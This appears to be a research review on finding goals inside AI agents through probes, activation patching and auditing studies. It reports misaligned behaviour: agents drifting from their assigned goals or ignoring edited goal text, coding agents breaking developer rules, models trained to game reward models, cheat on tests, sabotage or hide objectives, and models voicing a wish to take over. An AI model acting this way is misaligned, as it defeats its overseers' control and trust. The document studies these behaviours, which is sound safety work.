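One way to try to avoid these problems is to look inside the system. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained classifiers to tell from a network's activations whether it had learned from sparse or dense feedback. Sparse feedback arrives only occasionally, such as at the end of a task. Xu and Rivera took it to correspond to goal-directedness, so their classifiers were meant to detect whether a network was goal-directed.

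Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms. They add that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. Without an exact definition of goal-directedness, it is also hard to check whether a classifier that separates the two groups of networks has learned to recognise goal-directedness or is only detecting how the networks were trained.

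Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then tested whether a classifier could identify a network's task from its weights. Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. The researchers conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Its classifier used raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's used activations, and networks with very different weights can behave the same way. The small networks also did nothing but sort points into groups, so by Butlin's criterion they had no goals. The result is a good reason to doubt that a simple classifier can read a network's task from its weights, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent's activations represent an outcome while the agent works.

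### What looking inside can add

Behavioural scores are weakest when two systems behave alike in every test. On CoinRun's training levels, for example, a network gets the same MEG score for reaching the coin as for reaching the end of the level.

An interpretationist can reply that having a goal depends on what a system would do, even in untested situations. The network would always have run past a misplaced coin, so "it wants to reach the end" was always the better description. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but an overseer has to judge an agent from a limited number of tests. If she found that a state inside the network tracked the wall and controlled the network's movements, she could predict that it would run past the coin before anyone moved the coin. MacDermott et al. likewise expect that understanding a network's internals could reveal goals that still predict its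 behaviour in new conditions, though they considered behavioural methods more practical in 2024.

Internal states might also help to distinguish a mistaken belief from a different aim, which is what Arghal and colleagues used their decoded maps for. Suppose a coding agent keeps editing the wrong file. It may believe the fault is there, or it may be avoiding the right file. A developer could tell it where the fault is and see whether it changes course. If it didn't, she still wouldn't know whether it had disbelieved her or had some other aim. If a researcher could find and correct the state that held the agent's belief, that would be a more direct test, but the agent would have to be using that state, which is doubtful for the decoded maps.

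Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal evidence is not enough without behavioural evidence. A probe may show that a model treats a statement as true, but not whether the model believes the statement or merely accepts it for practical purposes. We can tell these apart in a person by changing what is at stake and seeing whether the person still relies on the statement. They think finding out what a model wants will similarly require observing it in many situations.

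An example from neuroscience involves fish that produce electric fields and adjust them to avoid interfering with one another. Researchers studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They learned from watching the fish hunt that prey produce much narrower signals. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. The researchers learned which signals to test by watching the fish's behaviour, but the mechanism they found was inside the fish.

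Attributing a goal to a whole agent doesn't rule out finding a part that tracks it. Dennett attributes beliefs to the whole thermostat, but we can still find its dial, and turning it changes which target temperature best predicts the thermostat's behavior. MacDermott and his co-authors hope to apply their measure to a network's hidden states, to see whether the network acts as if it had preferences about those states.

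Some systems may have no part that represents the goal itself. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked their progress through a task, and conclude that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. But an overseer who found similar states in a coding agent could learn the agent's estimate of its progress, even if no state represented the goal "all tests pass".

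Ward's requirement of a specific contribution implies that a part doesn't hold the goal just because damaging it makes the tests less likely to pass. A change is more revealing if it leaves the agent just as capable but makes a different goal the best predictor of what it does. Rewriting the developer's sentence often has this effect, and the same standard can apply to changes to the activations or weights.

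## Whether goal information read from a language model controls its actions

Probes on GPT-OSS-20B could read the approximate position of the goal square from the model's activations, but information must also steer behaviour to count as a goal representation. Researchers have copied activations between runs, and removed them, to test whether such information steers behaviour.

### Copying and removing activations

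*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher saves an activation from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the saved activation in place of the original. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

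*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) emphasises that what a positive result shows depends on how the two prompts differ. If two grids differ only in whether the goal is on the left or the right, patching between them can reveal where the model represents the goal's position, but not what makes the model head for goals, because that is the same in both runs.

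If copying a component leaves the model's answer unchanged, *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was somewhere else. Heimersheim and Nanda advise more caution, because the model may change its answer only if two components agree, in which case copying either one alone does nothing.

Researchers can also set activations to zero to test whether the model needs them, while patching them into a new context tests whether they are enough to redirect it. But zero isn't a neutral value for a network, and zeroing can create internal states that don't occur in training. Removing an important component can also make it look unimportant if backup components compensate for the loss. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

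| Experiment | If the agent's action changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Copy activations from a run with a different goal | They carry enough of the difference between the runs to redirect the agent | The difference may be elsewhere, or spread over several parts |
| Set activations to zero | The agent needs something there, or the zeros caused general damage | The agent may not need them, or a backup may have taken over |

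### Moving the goal between runs

Arghal and colleagues patched GPT-OSS-20B using pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of either the goal or the agent. They kept only pairs where the two grids had no best move in common and the model chose a best move in each. A successful patch therefore had to change the model's move, and poor navigation couldn't explain a failed patch.

The patching experiments copied activations at four places: all the grid tokens, only the squares that differed between the two grids, the end of the prompt, and the point between the reasoning and the move. Copying a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the move in 456 runs. Copying all layers together changed it, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the action. In 144 control runs where both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same, so patching hadn't simply damaged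 the model.

Neither of the successful patches identifies a state between input and output that represents the goal and directs the choice of move. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. Copying all the layers at the token just before the action copies the answer, because the last layer's activations there determine the next token.

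Arghal and colleagues infer that the information that selects the action is spread across layers. A patch at one layer may also come too late to affect some of the computation, because the model has already used the original grid in earlier layers to process later tokens. Arghal and colleagues describe their patching as preliminary and leave open whether the decoded maps causally affect the model's behaviour.

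### A robot whose goal researchers could edit

The effect of an edit can depend heavily on where and when it is made, as a study of a robot model shows. The model, OpenVLA, is built on the language model Llama 2. It takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs tokens that encode the robot arm's next movement. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested it in simulation on ten tasks in the same scene, so that only the instruction determined the goal.

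At layer 8, the researchers added a fixed set of numbers, calculated from other episodes, to the activations at the instruction's tokens. The robot then carried out a different task in 12 of 18 runs. Fixed edits and one-time patches at layers 12 to 20 redirected none of 158 runs. By layer 16, most of the information that determined the first number in the movement command had reached the last token of the prompt. Patching that token at layer 16 moved the first number 95% of the way to its value for the other task, but moved the other five by at most 4%. The model produces the numbers one at a time, and it could still draw on the unedited instruction while producing the later ones. Patching every movement token at layer 24 redirected 15 of 18 runs.

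The layer 8 edit is good evidence of a goal representation by Ward's standard. One fixed change led the robot to complete a different task, starting from several positions, and the robot had to respond to new camera images as it moved. But the evidence comes from only three pairs of tasks, and Srivastava and Aqlan note that a result of 0 out of 18 is compatible with a success rate of up to 18%.

Experiments with prohibitions on OpenVLA give reason for caution about reading goals from activations. After instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove", the robot carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs and completed no task in the other 25. A probe for the goal gave much the same reading for "not X" as for "X", and it raised an alarm in all 120 runs, including the 25 in which the robot did not do X. The probe may have been detecting the task the instruction mentioned rather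 than the one the robot was pursuing. OpenVLA's fine-tuning instructions contained no negations, so a model with more varied training might respond differently.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues asked whether a model's moves fit the information in its activations. They recorded 200 runs of GPT-OSS-20B on their grid with a key and a locked door, which included 3,194 decisions. At each decision, the model reasoned and then moved. The researchers also had it choose a move directly from the prompt, without reasoning, for comparison.

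For each decision, they estimated what the model believed and what it preferred. For beliefs, they trained probes to give probabilities for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They multiplied these probabilities and excluded impossible combinations to get a probability $q(s)$ for every possible state $s$. For preferences, they used the values $V$ they had fitted to the model's moves.

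The *belief-action gap* is the expected value that the model gives up by choosing action $a$ instead of the best action under the same beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\,V(s_{a'}) \;-\; \sum_s q(s)\,V(s_a),$$

where $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$. Suppose the probes give a 75% chance that the agent is on square A and a 25% chance that it is on square B. Going up leads to a state worth 4 from A and 0 from B, so its expected value is 3. Going right leads to a state worth 2 from A and 4 from B, so its expected value is $1.5 + 1 = 2.5$. If the model goes right, the gap is 0.5.

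With perfect information about its location, the model could do better still, going up from A and right from B to get 4 either way. The difference between 4 and 3, the best it can expect without that information, is the *value of perfect state information*. An agent can therefore lose value because its move doesn't fit its beliefs, because those beliefs are uncertain, or both.

| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
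|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The gap fell by more than 40% after reasoning, even though the model's position became harder to read. On states outside its training data, the position probe's top prediction was exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs without making its representation of its position more precise.

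Part of the fall in the gap may come from how the values were estimated. One set was fitted to the moves made without reasoning and another to the moves made after it, and the second set predicted the model's moves much better. Values that fit the moves better make those moves look closer to optimal, whatever the model believes. The gap also fell in the 2,465 decisions where all the probes were right both times, but that check concerns the beliefs, not the values.

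Before any reasoning, the model leaned towards moving to the right. It gave the move it eventually made an average probability of 0.66 when that move was to the right, but only 0.14 when it was up or down. Reasoning may therefore help the model partly by overcoming a habitual first answer.

In three cases the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when the researchers asked it separately, that the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the model may have worked out the answer only when asked. But they show that a model can be capable of stating a relevant fact and still make a move that conflicts with it.

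### When the model settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues tracked 1,276 decisions as they formed by cutting the model's reasoning short at up to 80 points in each and making it answer immediately. At every cut, they recorded the probability of each of the four moves. They define the *commitment point* as the earliest cut after which the most probable move never changes.

The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The average probability of the move that the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was almost the same when the researchers counted only cuts before the text had proposed any move, so the model wasn't just repeating a move it had already written down. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence where the model stated which move it had settled on. The preference had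 nearly always stabilised before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

"Commitment" is a strong word for this measure, because every sequence of preferences has a last change. Every decision therefore has a commitment point, which can be identified only afterwards. The model changed its preferred move six times on average before reaching that point. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move changed at least once later in 8.9% of cases.

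The model seldom changed its preferred move because it had corrected a mistake about the grid. The researchers asked it about nearby walls, the key and the door at points throughout its reasoning on 46 decisions. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but any of its answers became right or wrong at the same moment in only 14 of those cases. Sometimes the model switched from a good move to a bad one while all its answers stayed correct. The researchers didn't ask which outcome the model was trying to reach at each point, so they could have missed a temporary change of target.

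### Swapping the reasoning

Okcu and colleagues then gave the model the prompt from one decision followed by the start of its reasoning from another, where it had made a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning they transplanted, and the move that matched the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. It favored the move that matched the reasoning even when they transplanted just the first tenth. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning moved it to the intended action in only 1% of cases.

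They also added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the preferred move to the second choice when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time when the probability was 0.95 or above. A similar sentence that named no move changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

Editing activations had a much weaker effect. The researchers edited activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could estimate fairly well how decided the model was. Adding numbers associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding random numbers of the same size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision, at the most effective layer they tested, produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

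The written text itself acts through activations, so these results don't show that the text rather than the activations controls the model. The two kinds of intervention also differed greatly in scale. Transplanting half of a typical chain of reasoning replaces several hundred tokens, along with their activations at every layer. The activation edits changed 12 tokens and left the rest of the text in place, which still supported the original move. Some edits to OpenVLA similarly had limited effect because its unedited instruction was still available.

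The probe also measured how decided the model was, which may be stored separately from the choice of move. Okcu and colleagues say that their results don't rule out an effect of the information at this site, and that they couldn't check their methods against an edit known to work on this model because nobody has one. The added sentence is a better comparison because it is also short, but it states the answer just before the model has to give one. It may therefore trigger a particular move without affecting what the model is trying to achieve.

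### Neurons that estimate success

The experiments on grids mostly concern where things are and which way to move. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for an internal estimate of whether the model will succeed, which is closer to a goal. Their models solved problems, mainly in mathematics, and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The value of a half-finished solution is therefore the probability that the model will get the answer right.

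The researchers trained a small network to predict this value from one layer's activations. The training made each prediction agree with the next one, and the last prediction agree with the actual reward. They then ranked the activations by the size of their weights in the small network and discarded the lowest. Fewer than 1% of a layer's activations were enough to predict success about as well as the whole layer, and they call these *value neurons*. The name is an analogy with the brain, and each "neuron" is one number in the list that a layer passes on.

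*Dopamine neurons* are activations that predict how the value, meaning the model's chance of reaching a correct answer, changes from one paragraph of a solution to the next. The researchers measured these changes by having the model finish the solution several times from the end of each paragraph and counting how often it was right. One dopamine neuron peaked when the model found an important step and dipped when it made an error, but the relationship between predicted and measured changes was weaker overall. In one model, the correlation averaged 0.28 across all layers, counting only paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3.

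Removing value neurons did great damage. A version of the Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters normally solved 75.2% of the problems in a mathematics test called MATH500. The table gives its accuracy after Xu and colleagues set 1% of the activations in a single layer to zero:

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random activations removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
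| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

Removing the value neurons from layer 2 hardly changed factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. The researchers suggest that the neurons might be specific to reward.

At least some of this pattern has a simpler explanation. Mathematics problems usually take many steps to solve, and small errors in each step can add up to a wrong answer, while factual questions need only a short reply. Removing a part that matters for any long chain of reasoning would produce the same results, even if that part had nothing to do with reward. Removal also harmed mathematics least at layer 2, so that was the mildest place to test recall.

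Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They don't know whether training the small network on a different set of solutions would pick out the same neurons. The selected neurons may also overlap with unusually large activations, and zeroing a large activation changes the network more than zeroing a small one. Xu and colleagues tested several other ways of choosing influential activations, and all did less damage on average, but one that uses both weights and activations reduced accuracy in layer 3 to 48.2%.

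It is also unclear how much the early estimates depend on anything except the difficulty of the problem. The researchers scored how well each method distinguishes problems the model will solve from those it won't, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Before the model had written anything, value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two tests. Question length alone averaged 0.62, and for the smallest model it scored higher than the value neurons on both tests.

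### Estimating success and aiming at it

An agent that estimates its chance of success has success as a goal only if something in the agent uses the estimate to choose actions that make success more likely. For example, a spectator can judge which team will win without caring about the result, and a player who wants to lose also needs to judge it.

Xu and colleagues built a system that uses the estimates in this way. After each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates, and a program scored them with the probe for dopamine neurons and kept the best one. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program picked a candidate at random. The activations therefore contain information that would be useful for pursuing correct answers, but the experiment does not show that the model uses it for that purpose when it works alone, because the preference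 for higher scores came from the program.

Removing the neurons doesn't show that the model's estimate of its progress controls its actions either. An agent that had lost this estimate but could still reason should make worse decisions about which approach to continue. A fall to 1.2% looks more like a general loss of problem-solving ability. A better experiment would artificially raise the estimate while the model was following a bad approach. If the model normally abandons approaches because its estimate is low, it should now persist. If it switches approaches as often as before, the estimate probably doesn't guide that choice. Xu and colleagues name this kind of steering as a next step.

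*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* comes closer to that experiment. The researchers trained several language models in a maze they designed to have no emotional associations, and compared the models' activations on rewarded and punished paths. The pattern for punishment made words about failure and impossibility more likely. When the researchers added this pattern to the activations during unrelated tasks, the models described themselves more negatively. The researchers interpret the pattern as part of an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and report that the estimate already exists before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues likewise found that many of the value neurons in their trained models were also value neurons in the model they started from.

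In both studies, then, training with reward seems to have used the model's existing estimate of whether things are going well or badly. Such an estimate can affect behaviour without specifying an outcome to pursue. The same internal state could indicate that things are going badly when a coding agent's tests fail, when documentation is unclear or when a flight is sold out. Something else would have to determine what counts as doing well in each task.

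### Written reasoning as the carrier of the target

The grid experiments give good evidence that the written reasoning contains much of the information that determines the next move, but less evidence that this information includes the target. Okcu and colleagues used a single layout for all their decisions, so the goal square, the key and the door were in the same places in the prompt and in the transplanted reasoning. The decisions differed in where the agent was and whether it had the key or had opened the door. The transplanted text could therefore redirect the model just by misstating the agent's position or progress. That would also explain why the first tenth of the reasoning was enough to redirect it, since the model uses most of its early sentences to work out what the grid contains.

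Some of the transplants may have changed an intermediate target. If the agent in the prompt already had the key but the transplanted reasoning came from an agent still looking for it, the text would have sent the model after the key again. The published averages don't separate these cases from the others. To test the final target, researchers could mark two squares on a grid, name one in the prompt, and transplant reasoning that leads to the other. If the model found its own way to the second square from several starting positions, and went around walls the transplanted text didn't mention, the text would have replaced its goal. If the model only copied the next move, the text would have triggered that move without replacing the goal.

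A coding agent's reasoning could affect its goal in the same way. If the agent writes early on that it only needs to fix the login test, that sentence may influence its next commands more than the developer's request for all the tests to pass, even though both are in the context. An overseer could delete or correct the sentence and see whether the agent returns to the wider task. She shouldn't wait for the agent to state its decision, because in the grids the model's preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens before it appeared in the text.

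## What governs behaviour when the written goal and training disagree

When a developer's request and the model's training favour the same action, an agent's behaviour can't show which is responsible. Behaviour is more informative when the two conflict. If a developer tells a coding agent to export customer records with the names left in, and it keeps removing them, something other than her instruction is directing it. That need not be a goal in the weights, because the agent may have misunderstood her or may be copying its own earlier steps. To trace the behaviour to the weights, researchers can give different models the same text, or compare one model before and after training.

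### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues created a small conflict by adding a key to some of their grids. When a locked door blocked the way, GPT-OSS-20B collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In this setting, 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, though some would have done so by chance. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

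In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one contained a key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference would take each path about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that the goal in the prompt was competing with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. The prompt also explained what the letter K stood for, so the text itself may have drawn the model's attention to the key. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the text but call the object a pebble. If the model then ignored it, the association with keys probably caused the original behaviour.

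This kind of association is in the weights, but it may not be a goal. The model may treat a move towards a key as a likely next move without aiming to have the key. One way to test this would be to state in the prompt that picking up a key now loses points, which is a version of outcome devaluation. In the existing runs on grids without a door, the written goal nearly always determined where the model ended up, and the key mostly affected its route.

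### Pressure during a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied conflicts that build up over many steps. Their agents managed the investments of a fictional firm. The system prompt gave each agent one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the simulation then pushed it towards the other goal. Each agent read news about the firm's struggles, emails from unhappy stakeholders and, once it began to shift, praise for doing so. None of these messages directly told it to change its goal.

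The researchers call a departure from the original goal *goal drift*, and measure it as

$$\text{GD} = \phi_b - \phi_e,$$

where $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when there is no pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. A rise counts as zero.

With a prompt that only stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Training may have made them more likely to abandon a profit goal than an environmental one, but the environmental messages may just have been more persuasive. While designing the experiment, the researchers noticed that blunt demands for change worked less well than messages that appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to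 show.

Adding a few sentences to the prompt, stating for example that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore emissions, reduced the drift significantly in every case. Some of the earlier drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a firm that wants profit may also care about emissions.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and they drifted more after a longer first phase. They drifted much less when the researchers filled the first phase with a single repeated token, so distance from the instructions doesn't seem to be the main reason. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. An agent that copied the strings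 couldn't use its trading tools, so it got the worst possible score.

Arike and colleagues regard this as suggestive evidence that agents drift by continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour. The tendency to continue patterns comes from the weights, but the pattern itself comes from the context and is neither the written goal nor an objective from training.

### Continuing another agent's drift

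Newer models resist the original pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation to test models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted over 30 steps.

The researchers then gave these models the record of a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt. In a similar emergency room simulation, where the agent ordered a queue of patients, only Qwen3-235B failed to recover well from the same kind of handover.

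Another experiment tested whether an overseer can redirect an agent by editing its goal text. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept seeking profit, although Sonnet usually switched when it could reason first. These failures show that an agent's history can outweigh its current goal text. They don't show that the models had acquired a lasting goal of making money, because the researchers didn't announce the change and the simulated messages were now pushing towards profit.

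The models also differed when two written goals conflicted. The system prompt set profit as the goal, and a user message straight after it set low emissions as the goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and Sonnet without reasoning mostly followed the user message. Each model's training helped determine which goal it acted on.

### Instructions that oppose trained values

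The clearest evidence that the weights influence behaviour comes from coding agents. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put a rule in a file that the runtime adds to the system prompt, then gave the agent 12 programming requests in random order. In one project, the rule required the agent to export user records without anonymising them, under an authorised agreement. The code contained comments against the rule, some reporting complaints from privacy auditors. In a reversed version, the rule required anonymised records and the code contained comments in favour of keeping the details. Two other pairs of rules set security against convenience and security against speed.

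GPT-5 mini never broke the rule against anonymising without pressure, but broke it almost every time under pressure. In the project that set speed against security, the rule required skipping a security check, but under pressure the model was adding the check in all ten runs by the ninth request. It seldom broke the rule when the rule favoured privacy or security and the comments opposed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar imbalance in two of the three projects. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the reverse in the privacy project, where it stopped anonymising in response to comments.

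Because the models had the same runtime, rules and kinds of comments, the differences between them come mainly from their weights. It's harder to compare the two directions for a single model, because a warning from auditors gives an agent a better reason to break a rule than a complaint about lost accuracy does. A careful agent might also infer from the warning that the developer would no longer want the rule followed.

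Breaking the rule also doesn't show that a model has privacy as a goal. The researchers made each choice binary so that a program could score it, and in the privacy project the choice was whether to write "True" or "False" in one place. A habit of writing the safer value would produce the same score. The study offers some evidence against a mere habit, since a second model read GPT-5 mini's work in the speed project and judged that it had explicitly planned the violations. A stronger test would be to remove the anonymising option and see whether the agent protected the records in another way, such as by deleting the names first. The researchers could also tell the agent that all the records were invented. An agent that cared about people's privacy would then have no reason to break the rule.

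### Objectives that appear in no instruction

In the drift experiments, the text supplied both the goal and the arguments against it. Researchers can isolate the contribution of training by training a model to pursue an objective that no instruction mentions. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and others, 2025) did this and asked teams of investigators to find the objective. The model had learned to please *reward models*, the networks that score answers during training, by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one successful method, which was to examine the model with *sparse autoencoders*. These break activations down into patterns that people can often interpret, but using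 them requires access to the network's internals.

An AI agent has since passed the same test. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes the agent, which could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one example, it used those tools to hypothesise that the model recommends bottled water too often, and then confirmed it.

Recommending bottled water is only a habit unless the same aim also explains behaviour that training never rewarded, in which case it is evidence of an objective. Anthropic reproduced the hidden-objective model using the open model Llama 3.3 70B, starting with documents that described 52 biases of reward models. Anthropic reports that generalisation tests showed the model had internalised the objective. If a model exploits a bias it has only read about, its behaviour can't be explained as a set of separate habits that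 training rewarded for each bias.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and, in most configurations, use one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was correct.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
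| Making the model continue plain text, outside the chat format | Control of the exact input | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message | Control of the exact input | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | Control of the answer's opening | 51.6% |
| Adding a pattern associated with honesty to the activations | Activations | 22.3% |

Another model supplied the three best tools with many varied inputs, without which they were no better than chat. These tools worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, perhaps because a model that continues plain text can reproduce the contents of those documents. An investigator could then discover the behaviour without finding the state that causes it.

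Internal evidence was sometimes useful but easy to misread. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found patterns related to competitive programming, but investigators still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Many of the 14 behaviours, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, don't require an objective. The model that secretly steers conversations to make users attached to it is closer to having one.

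### Why the training method matters

An objective can affect a model's behaviour and still be hard to detect in its activations. Szablewski and colleagues gave small models harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation concerned the military. They used several training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each habit about equally often. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's outputs. The best results generally required comparing the trained model with the original, and an overseer of a new commercial model may have no suitable model for comparison.

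Failing to find an objective in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the weights don't contain one. Finding one can also be misleading. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined two published collections of such models and found that some training methods had made their chat and written reasoning noticeably worse. Measures of these side effects predicted how well interpretability tools recovered the behaviour.

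Whether a model has learned to hide what it does also matters. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and didn't flag two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide anything.

### Goals that belong to a character

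On another account, an AI assistant's goals belong to a character that the network depicts. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, compare a language model to an author, an idea they credit to earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas in 2022. In pretraining, the network learns to model many real and fictional people, including what they want. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies the user reads. The researchers think it's sensible to attribute goals to the Assistant even if it's doubtful whether the network has any of its own.

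On this account, a goal is spread over several places. The weights hold the range of possible characters, the context helps to select one, and the activations represent its traits during a run. Marks and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-4o in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour strengthened a pattern of activations. The same pattern occurs when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. When researchers directly strengthened the pattern, the model misbehaved more often, and when they weakened it, the model misbehaved less often.

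The account predicts that, in a conflict, the model will do what its current character would do, given everything in the context. A conscientious engineer might take a warning from privacy auditors more seriously than a rule about data quality, as GPT-5 mini did. Thirty steps of green investments suggest a manager who cares about the environment, so a model that takes over from there might continue in that role. The random strings in Arike and colleagues' experiment are harder to explain this way. Few characters speak in random strings, yet agents drifted further from their goal as the number of strings grew, which looks more like copying.

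The account better explains a result about insecure code. Models trained to write insecure code for ordinary requests also began to say they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Models trained on essentially the same code didn't develop this wider hostility when the requests asked for insecure code, so a habit of writing bad code wouldn't explain it. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that sabotaging an unsuspecting user suggests a malicious character, while meeting a request for insecure code suggests an obedient one.

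The account also gives auditors a reason to distrust confessions. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had given the model this goal. More likely, the network supplied a secret that would suit an AI character. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models often confessed to faults they didn't have when the investigator added the honesty pattern to their activations.

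Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of an AI assistant's goals belong to the Assistant character. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator with no goals. At the other, it has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. In between, training might create a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to depict someone who lies, or to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, no character is lying, so an overseer looking for an intention to deceive would miss the mechanism that hides the knowledge.

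In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a preference while continuing a user's message rather than writing the Assistant's reply. In the message, a coin flip would decide between a probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water, and the text stopped just before the result. The model chose "heads", which led to the harmless problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared in many of the 50 prompt variants, while the pretrained version of the model usually gave both results about equal probability. Since the prompts were the same, the difference must come from later training.

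Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against the extreme view that a fully trained model still does nothing but predict text, though many of the views they discuss can explain it. On a looser version of the simulator view, for example, the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text. But the result might also reflect a habit of avoiding words that lead to harmful content. Even outside a chat, Sonnet 4.5 changes the subject when a text begins to explain how to make anthrax. Researchers could separate a preference from that habit by using two harmless tasks, one of which the model reliably prefers. If the model still predicted the result that led to its preferred task, avoidance of harmful text couldn't be the reason.
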